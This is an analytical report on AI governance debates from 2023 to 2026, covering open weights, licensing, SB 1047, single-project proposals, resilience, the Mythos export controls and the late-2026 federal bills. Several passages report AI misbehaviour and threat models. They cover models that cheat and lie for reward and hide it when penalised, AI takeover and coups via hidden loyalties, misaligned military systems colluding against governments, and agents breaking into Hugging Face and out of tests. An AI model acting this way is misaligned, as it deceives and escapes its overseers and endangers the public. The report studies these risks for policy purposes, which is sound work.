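- treating licences for advanced models as the obvious policy, as many people worried about existential risk did for some months in 2023
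- asking everyone for a "theory of victory", as if the future had to reach one planned end state

She helped run two workshops on how licensing might work in August 2023, and they concluded that it wasn't feasible, at least then.

Postrel also lists five features of good rules for a dynamic society, and Toner matches several of them to AI policies. The table adds a liability law, which would suit the feature Toner leaves without an example, and some policies that would go against each feature.

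| Postrel's rule | A policy that fits | A policy that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Let people act on their own knowledge | Open models; making companies publish what they know about risks | Requiring permission to train a model |
| Govern simple, general units that people can combine in many ways | Making people pay for damage they cause, with or without AI | Detailed rules for one kind of model |
| Allow credible, lasting commitments that people can enforce | Outside audits | Promises that companies can drop at will |
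| Protect criticism, competition and feedback | Protecting whistleblowers; open models | Merging all developers into one |
| Provide a framework for competing, more specific rules | Several independent auditing bodies | One world authority that sets every rule |

Toner supports open models but wants some precautions before a company releases the weights of the most advanced ones.

Her main warning is to the critics, who can be right that a remedy is bad and still have no answer to the danger. People could use AI to seize power and keep it, AI systems could take over, or humans could gradually hand over so many decisions that they lose control of their own future. Any of these would end dynamism. She thinks a busy economy of inventive machines wouldn't count as dynamic if the humans were dead or powerless. But she also says preventing these disasters by giving a few people enormous power would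 be a failure.

Toner doesn't claim to have a solution, and Postrel's rules have an important limit here. Dynamic societies learn by trial and error, as when a terrible restaurant closes and the next owner does better. This works only when the errors are small enough for everyone else to carry on.

### One holder or a thousand

The choice between sharing powerful AI and restricting it can be framed as a comparison of two risks. If *n* people or groups each hold a powerful AI, and each independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe with it, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If only one group holds the AI, that group has some probability *q* of using it to take power over everyone else.

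| Chance that each holder causes a catastrophe (*p*) | 10 holders | 1,000 holders | 1 million holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% |

If *q* is 10%, sharing the AI among 1,000 holders is much more dangerous than leaving it with one when *p* is 0.1%, and much safer when *p* is 0.0001%. The two risks are equal when *p* is about one in 9,500. With a million holders, *p* would have to be below about one in 9.5 million for sharing to be safer. Nobody can estimate *p* that precisely, so two reasonable people can easily disagree about whether sharing is safer.

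This calculation leaves out defence. If 0.1% is the chance that a holder attempts a catastrophe, other people would have to stop about nine in ten attempts to bring the 63% risk down to 10%. Howard argues that wider access itself improves defence. For example, if ten holders face defenders who stop half of all attempts, the risk is 0.5%. If 1,000 holders face defenders who stop 99.9%, it is 0.1%. So sharing can make the world safer, but with 100 times as many holders, the share of attempts that get through must fall to less than a hundredth of what it was.

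It also treats every holder as independent. If all 1,000 run the same model, and there is a 5% chance that a hidden flaw makes it turn against people, the risk from that flaw is about 5% whether one group holds the model or 1,000 do. Relying on a few suppliers creates the same problem on a smaller scale, since a fault at one of the three big companies could affect thousands of its customers on the same day. Correlation can also lower the estimated risk of sharing. If the 1,000 holders would all misuse the AI in exactly the same circumstances, the 63% would fall to 0.1%.

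A sole holder can lose control of the AI or let thieves copy it, and one of 1,000 holders might get far enough ahead to rule the rest, so neither arrangement is sure to last. A dictatorship that never ends might also be worse than a terrorist attack that kills a million people.

### Whether defence can keep up

Accelerationists mostly expect good uses of AI to beat bad ones. Marc Andreessen argued in a June 2023 essay that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster, and that governments should work with companies to use AI for defence. He wanted both big companies and open-source developers to build as fast as they could.

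According to the d/acc research group, Buterin proposed an alternative called d/acc in November 2023, in reply to Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, where "differential" means that people should speed up some technologies more than others. He thinks it is a mistake to leave out any part of the approach. Spreading power without strengthening defence leaves the world open to catastrophe, or to a strongman who offers protection from it. Strengthening defence through a central authority is risky because the authority may be the source of the danger. Trying to stop progress gives up huge benefits and lets whoever cheats get ahead.

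He imagines a new virus in 2042. People have cheap devices that detect it in the air, buildings filter their air well, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60% of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies out. As a rough illustration, suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. If filtering halves that to 1.5, and 60% of people then take precautions that stop them passing on the virus, each case leads to only 0.6 more. None of these defences requires monitoring what people do in laboratories or on computers.

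Buterin admits that the safety community had a strong objection, that this plan might work over 50 years but superintelligence might be only a few years away. So he considered what rules he would accept if time were short. He would begin with liability, making people pay for damage that AI causes. Users would be liable first, but companies could be too, and so could anyone whose poorly secured equipment an AI hacked and used for harm. That would give owners of servers and laboratories a reason to secure them.

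If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Each industrial AI chip would stop working unless it received three signatures a week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so no government could exempt its own army.

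This is less dictatorial than a single authority, but it still gives each of the three bodies the power to stop the chips. If each had a 1% chance in any week of refusing to sign, by mistake or as a threat, the chance of at least one needless stoppage in a year would be 79%. Requiring only two of the three signatures would cut that to about 1.5%, but would make it harder to stop the chips when it mattered. Buterin regards the scheme as a way to gain time, because he expects that whatever a supercomputer can do, a laptop will be able to do about five years later.

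The harder question for d/acc is whether defence will always spread power. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra compares AI defence to police who need cars to catch criminals in cars. Developers already need AI to patch flaws as fast as AI finds them. But if small drones could hunt down and kill anyone, people might need AI surveillance and a drone police force for protection. Unlike an air filter, a drone police force would give whoever controls it power over the people it protects.

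### If alignment is hard

The arguments for control and for openness both assume that an AI does what its holder wants. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks today's training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to hide it better. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast as they can.

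If he is right, even a well-meaning holder of AI is dangerous, and neither sharing AI nor restricting it does much good. Limiting the number of holders could still help, because a few developers can agree to slow down more easily than thousands can. Christiano wants them to slow down now, while they build the security and oversight needed to stop later. That requires control over AI systems and companies, and it affects public access mostly by delaying it.

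Cotra adds a case in which rivalry gives no protection. The American and Chinese armed forces might both come to depend on AI systems trained in much the same way. If both countries' systems were misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments. People who want many competing AIs to check each other assume this won't happen.

Andreessen's allies reject the premise, and so do some less enthusiastic critics. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* says there is little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition. But it adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, so doubts about alignment don't remove the danger of people misusing AI.

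### Coups and the case for a single project

Some of the most detailed work on concentrated power now comes from researchers in the AI safety community, though critics often write as if people who fear AI had never worried about it. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that includes William MacAskill, published a report on coups that use AI. An army of machines that obeyed one person would never refuse an order, whereas people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them. The August 1991 coup in Moscow, for example, failed partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament.

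Their report describes three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems whose makers gave them hidden loyalties, and a few people having abilities that nobody else can match. It recommends that AI systems refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, that outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and that more than one group have access to powerful abilities. The first two recommendations are controls on AI and its makers. The third supports sharing access, but with other institutions rather than the general public.

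In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, posted on LessWrong, nonplus (2026) estimated a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are a dictatorship overtaking the democracies in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only company bosses add up to about 8%, because their governments can usually stop them.

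These numbers are largely guesses, as the post says, but the routes are useful for judging policies. Slowing AI only in democracies would make it easier for a dictatorship to overtake them. Merging the companies under government control would make it easier for an elected leader to seize power. The 23% also applies to a world that may well have several competing companies, so having many holders doesn't eliminate the risk of a power grab.

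This makes the case for a single project look weaker than it did. Its supporters argue that one developer would have no rival to race against, would be easier to supervise, and could put all its resources into guarding one set of secrets. Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues came to a similar view in 2013 with their model of racing teams. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) goes through these arguments and finds most of them uncertain:

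- American companies would stop racing each other, but China might respond by speeding up.
- Thieves would have fewer targets, but a much better reason to attack the one that remained.
- A larger American lead would leave more time for caution, but leaders who had promised to beat China might not use it.

A single project would more clearly concentrate power. With no competitors, it would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice wrongdoing. It would also work closely with the government, so two centres of power would become one. Its founders could write in checks and balances, but nothing would obviously stop the project from ignoring them later. Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good.

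Some people would prefer an international project, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* drafts a treaty for one. Many countries would share control, which would make it harder for any one leader to take over. But whoever runs the first successful project could end up governing the world without anyone having chosen that, a possibility Forethought's *AGI and World Government* examines. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided EA Forum post, argues for worrying about one project developing AGI first, but accepts that separate projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

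### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to stay widely available. If so, keeping them from dangerous people can't be the main defence, and society must get better at withstanding misuse and accidents. They call this resilience and consider it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They accept that AI will transform society and want research on making it safe, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, which leaves time to adapt. For example, AI may discover drugs quickly, but testing them on patients still takes years.

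They have a low opinion of both usual answers. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, while other people treat today's professions and rules as sacred, even when technology could improve on them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the argument at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. *AI is Not Normal Technology* answers that they may be roughly right about jobs in 2035, but that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier invention.

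Someone who expects a sudden takeover will find resilience inadequate, but even if its supporters are right about AI, they still have to find a way to fund it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that too little money goes to preparing for failures because whoever pays gets only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a company could spend $10 million on a warning system that would save 1,000 organisations, itself included, $100,000 each. The total benefit would be $100 million, but the company would get only $100,000 of it, so it won't build the system. Resilience therefore needs public money or rules that make companies contribute. Its supporters may want fewer restrictions than advocates of licensing do, but they can't leave everything to the market. Governments may have their own reasons to pay. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written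 for RAND by Brian Jackson (2026), argues that resilience should be a core part of a country's strategy for competing in AI.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The table sets out how the four positions differ. People within each camp disagree, so it shows typical views.

| Position | Attack and defence | Alignment | Whom they trust least | The mistake they most fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists | Good uses of AI will win | Not a serious problem | Regulators | Losing years of progress |
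| Defensive accelerationists | Depends on which technologies people build | Serious, so keep AI as a tool | Any central power, especially armed forces | Permanent rule by a few people or by AI |
| Supporters of a single project | Attack may well win | Hard, and racing makes it harder | Reckless rivals | Losing control of AI, or letting dangerous models spread |
| Supporters of resilience | Defence can cope if society invests in it | One safeguard among several | People sure enough of their forecasts to impose drastic rules | Drastic rules based on a wrong forecast |

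Howard and the people he criticises both warn against doing something irreversible. He compares bad AI rules to leaded petrol, which stayed on sale for decades because it was profitable. But once a company publishes a model's weights, people can copy them, and no law can recall every copy. A government that wrongly delays a release can still allow it a year later.

That is a good reason to delay the release of a model that might be very dangerous, but not to ban it permanently. The delay must also be safe. If the company uses the model during that year to build a much better one, or a government uses it to spy on its opponents, the public may never catch up. Buterin's weekly signatures would avoid this problem by stopping everyone's large computers at the same time. For a single model, a similar safeguard would be to give outside researchers and the people who run hospitals, banks and power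 grids full access during the delay, so that they can find the weaknesses before everyone else can exploit them.

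## Open weights, licensing and restricted release

In 2026, AI companies and the US government limited access to several powerful models, and members of Congress wrote the strongest AI bills so far. These decisions are better evidence about the dispute than essays, because people had to take a side and some lost money as a result. If effective altruism drives the demand for control, EA ties should predict who supports each restriction. The main rival explanations are commercial interest and beliefs about the danger.

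### Licensing in 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 white paper that Howard attacked, gave three reasons why ordinary product law would not be enough for the most capable models. Dangerous abilities can turn up unexpectedly, safeguards often fail once a model is in wide use, and models spread through theft, copying or open release. Besides the standards and possible licences, the paper called for governments to keep track of who was building such models. Its lead author, Markus Anderljung, works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

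OpenAI also publicly called for licences, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. So in 2023 EA ties and the market leader's commercial interest both predicted support for licensing, and nobody could tell which mattered more. The two soon diverged. Altman turned against licensing, and some safety advocates dropped it because they, like participants in Toner's workshops, found it unworkable. According to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), when Trump returned to office in January 2025, he told officials to end every measure his predecessor had adopted to regulate advanced models.

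The idea kept support among people with no link to effective altruism. In 2025 Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

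### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first serious attempt to address the risk of AI catastrophe in American law. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a way to shut a model down before they began training it, and they would have had to test whether it could help with disasters such as biological attacks and accept outside audits. If a model harmed people, the state's attorney general could have sued the developer.

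The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that had received large grants from Open Philanthropy, co-sponsored the bill. Geoffrey Hinton supported it, while most of the big companies and Andreessen's firm opposed it. Myrow (2024) found in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI* that neither the industry nor the politicians had divided neatly. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who invests in AI start-ups, said the bill would make companies spend money on lawyers without making anyone safer, because the maker of a general-purpose technology couldn't know what the law required. Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat like the bill's author, called it well intentioned but ill informed.

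EA ties explain much about who promoted SB 1047 but much less about who supported it. Gary Marcus, long a sceptic about language models, called the backlash against the bill misguided. Elon Musk defended it although his own company, xAI, was building models large enough for it to cover. Commercial interest better explains the positions of the other companies, since most of those that would have had to comply objected, though Anthropic was a partial exception.

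Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill judged a model by its size and cost. He argued that a small model in charge of something important might be more dangerous than a large one that answers customers' questions. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), state legislators then moved from liability towards transparency, with bills in California, New York and Michigan that would make the largest developers publish their safety plans.

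### Releasing a model and deploying it

In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Jeremy Howard (2024) criticizes SB 1047 for regulating the release of AI models and argues that the law should cover only their deployment. He defines release as giving a model's weights and code to somebody else, and deployment as running it as part of a working system, such as ChatGPT, either for customers or inside the company. Because big companies mostly deploy their models and rarely release them, he argues, a law about release would burden open developers and leave OpenAI and Google almost untouched. His earlier essay gave much the same reason for regulating only use.

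His best example is a Chinese model, Qwen 2. When asked about the detention camps for Uyghurs, it called them a lie. After other developers retrained it for about 0.03% of the original training time, it described the detention of a million or more people. The author of SB 1047 had said that a developer would escape responsibility for a modified model only if the modification used more than 25% of the original computing power, over 800 times as much. If somebody spent $30,000 altering a model that had cost $100 million, the original developer would therefore still be responsible for the result.

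That is a strong objection to making developers liable for whatever anyone does with their models, but a weaker reason to ignore release. Rules about deployment work on a bank or a hospital, which has an address and wants to obey the law. They do little about a criminal who runs a modified copy at home, and the last chance to refuse that person access was when the model was released.

Under Howard's distinction, running a model inside the company counts as deployment, which settles a question his earlier essay left open. His rule would therefore have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test. After publishing, he also learned that the California legislature's advisers had intended their definition of AI to cover systems rather than bare models, as he had recommended.

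### How much danger an open model adds

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and existing software. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts at a certain fraud succeed with existing tools. If a new open model raises that to 110, its marginal risk is the ten additional frauds.

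The measure can be misleading when models are released one after another. If each new model raises the number of successful frauds by 10%, no single release looks alarming, but ten in a row raise the number from 100 to 259. A regulator needs to compare each model with both the previous one and a fixed starting point.

The best evidence about biological weapons, the most feared use, was fairly reassuring as of 2025. In a randomised trial that summer by Active Site, a research nonprofit, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind that virus research requires. Of those who could use leading AI models, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. However, the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the trial was too small to rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate. Open models were no better than closed ones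 at the time, so they probably added little either. The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

OpenAI tried a different method before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, as a determined misuser might. The retrained model was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had not classed as high-risk, and only slightly ahead of existing open models in biology. This is the right kind of test, though the company that ran it also wanted to release the model. The comparison with o3 also understates the risk of open weights, because OpenAI could monitor how people used o3 and close their accounts.

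In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Closed access did not prevent the attacks, but it let Anthropic notice them, ban the accounts and warn the victims, which nobody could have done if the group had used a downloaded model.

The clearest harm from open models so far is their use in an existing crime, making child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets such imagery taken offline, found 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It has reported that offenders favour open image generators, which they can run in private and adapt. Making this material doesn't require a very capable model, so a licensing law for the most expensive models would not stop it.

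### Safeguards that survive modification

Much of the case against open weights rests on how easily people can remove a model's safeguards. Developers usually add these at the end of training, which teaches the model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in place. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that can't be removed, but a team led by Xiangyu Qi showed in 2024 that small changes to the attack could defeat several of them.

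Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues had more success in 2025 by filtering texts about dangerous biology out of the training data of a fairly small model. The model was no worse at unrelated tasks, and it resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. But it could still use dangerous information included in a prompt, so filtering would be less useful for an AI agent that can search for what it doesn't know. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, because a model that can't find weaknesses in software would be a poor programmer.

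Open developers now have a method that can lower one of the worst risks at little cost, which weakens the case for a general ban on open weights. The companies with the most capable models would still have to show that it works on their models.

### What a lag of some months is worth

The best open models are now mostly Chinese. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The figures differ partly because Chinese companies have not always made the best open models.

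An American ban on publishing weights would not touch those models, so most of the burden would fall on American researchers and start-ups. The ban would still matter for a model well ahead of any freely available one. Holding such a model back gives defenders some months to prepare, and the value of those months depends on how fast they work. If defenders with early access fixed a fifth of the remaining flaws in their software each month, 51% would be left after three months and 21% after seven. The lag before free models catch up supports delaying release, but gives little support to a permanent restriction.

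Market position predicts companies' attitudes to open weights better than anything else. Meta released its model weights while it was behind its competitors, and in July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said the company would have to be careful about what it released as its models improved. OpenAI kept its language models closed for years, then released gpt-oss after free Chinese models had become popular. The Trump administration promoted open models in its July 2025 action plan as part of the contest with China. Helen Toner also broadly supports open models, despite her EA ties.

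### Mythos and the June directives

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it gave access to the model to about a dozen large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and some 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic hoped they would repair weaknesses before attackers could find them, preventing a wave of cyberattacks on the banks, hospitals and public services that rely on this software.

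Anthropic chose who got access. A hospital that wasn't on the list had to wait for its suppliers to send a repair, which is close to Howard's two-tier world. According to Klare, experts soon realised that other companies, some of them Chinese, had similar abilities or would have them before long. Restricting access therefore gave only a short head start.

Anthropic's model Mythos did more than any argument to change the administration's mind about government control of AI. On February 12, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told Utah Republicans that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and the bill later died. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's two best models, Mythos and Fable, off the market.

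Trump's executive order of June 2 let the National Security Agency decide which models are advanced enough to need attention, and set up a scheme for developers to submit them voluntarily for review before release. A June 5 memorandum covered the government's own use of AI. Nguyen and Horowitz (2026) explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* that it tells agencies to adopt AI faster, end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, and ensure that no supplier can disable a system without official approval. It also forbids unlawful surveillance of Americans. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, sees more continuity than change in the memorandum, but wonders whether anyone trusts this White House to keep its accountability promises.

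The executive order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that a licensing system emerged anyway. Two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and Sam Altman said publicly that officials had asked for the limited launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a general launch. In August the White House finished its voluntary framework and kept it secret.

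The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of Trump, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to the method because nobody outside the government knew the standard a model had to meet, and a president could use such a power to favour one company or party. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, add that the limits on both companies ended within weeks through informal negotiation. An ordinary licence at least comes with published rules and a right of appeal. Howard's warning about concentrated power fits this arrangement better than it fits the white paper he was attacking.

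Ties to EA wrongly predict who restricted the release of AI models. By July, the administration had controlled the release of models from two companies, which is more than SB 1047's supporters ever achieved, yet it spent September calling AI safety a dystopian ideology. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) attributes the shift to Mythos's hacking abilities. Officials who had dismissed predictions responded to a demonstration, as the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting experiment had said they would. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic may also have made it more willing to use force against that company.

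### The bills of late 2026

Congress started from a compromise, the draft Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June. It combined safety rules for developers with a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models. Some of the industry disliked the rules because of the audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. One safety group told Roll Call that the rules did too little (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock thought the rules were the best federal proposal yet, but judged that blocking state laws would make the whole draft do more harm than good.

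Obernolte and Trahan then split up the draft, and on July 23 introduced its safety core as the FRONTIER Act, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how the July version would work:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a report on its abilities and risks, and tell the government about serious incidents.
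- A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years must also follow a published safety plan and pay for a yearly audit.
- One with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion must let a private verifier, licensed by the government, check its work continuously.
- The commerce secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent risk of catastrophe, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

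This bill licenses the verifier rather than the model. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face as a loss of control. An emergency order would have required evidence of something much worse to come.

The FRONTIER Act would also restrain the government. A provisional suspension would end after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary makes a fresh finding. The company could demand a hearing and go to court. Federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophe only through the Act. This would make the improvised controls of June much harder to repeat, although an official might still claim a different reason.

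In November and December, three bills replaced the single earlier one. Trahan revised her bill so that stronger state laws would remain in force, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act. The Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three.

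| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Not required | Required | Models must meet federal safety standards |
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to stop a model | Yes | Yes | Yes, including emergency orders almost at once |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |
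| Sponsors | Democrat | Democrat | Two Democrats, one Republican |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to the licensing that OpenAI asked for in 2023, and Hashim and colleagues note that it would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act goes further in other ways. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which covers what Howard called internal deployment. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models do to others. Officials could limit how fast a company's models improve, or require that people stay in charge of AI research. But most of this would begin 18 months after the bill became law, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, the main rules would start in September 2028.

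### Who backs the bills

People who agree on little else supported the FRONTIER Act. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right that favours new technology, praised it, and so did *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong. Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, told the Los Angeles Times that it was a "positive step" (*This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, 2026). Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates both backed disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

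State laws divide them more. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which lobbies for technology companies, wants one national rulebook and estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. A letter against the freeze in the June draft was signed by 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind the Utah bill. By the end of June, Fiefia had unseated a state senator with 69.5% of the vote. Commercial interest explains the association's position well, but Fiefia fits neither the EA explanation nor the usual picture of his party.

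In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs gave as her reasons that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other firms. Schiff said that competition makes voluntary promises hard to keep, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Trump prefers the voluntary accord of September, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has encouraged "self-policing".

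Anthropic is the hardest case to explain by EA ties. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as on the defensive. The most EA-connected of the big developers had asked for lighter rules than Congress was offering, and Hashim's outlet, which criticised it, gets most of its money from EA's largest funder. Commercial interest seems to explain Anthropic's position better than EA ties do.

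Six weeks later Dario Amodei published a different outline. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he proposed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, that evaluators should work inside the companies, and that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. He also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The change could reflect real fear, the reaction to the leak or both. The delay is better evidence of fear than the outline is, because a delay costs money.

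Amodei still opposes a pause or a ban. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Casar and Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban such AI permanently and create a cabinet department for AI, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Their proposal is the most restrictive of all, and it comes from the part of American politics most hostile to billionaires, including those who fund AI safety.

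### Models and discoveries that companies keep back

In September, OpenAI cancelled its planned model release rather than giving selected outsiders access first, as Anthropic had with Mythos. No law required OpenAI to cancel. It had few EA ties left by then, but it had good commercial reasons for care, since a second disaster so soon after the Hugging Face break-in could have damaged its business far more than losing a product.

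The companies have also begun to restrict what their models discover. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. Hashim and colleagues report that the NSA then urged immediate action to upgrade cryptographic standards. According to The New York Times, the agency also asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the NSA.

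In a joint statement on December 5, the companies did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They want to prevent criminals or foreign governments from exploiting a weakness before banks, businesses and public offices have replaced the methods it affects. For now, the companies and the government decide who learns the details.

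A discovery is harder to hold back than a model, because another team can make it independently. If ten other teams each have a 5% chance of finding the same weakness in any month, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% after one month and 95% after six. Secrecy is useful only if repairs happen faster than that. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

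The NSA has tried something similar before. In 1977 one of its employees warned that academics who published work on cryptography might be breaking export law. They kept publishing, and their methods were later used to protect online payments. The agency eventually settled for commenting on papers that researchers submitted voluntarily. This time companies hold the findings, and they share much of the agency's concern. Goldwasser disagrees with the agency about whether delay would work, and neither view has anything to do with effective altruism.
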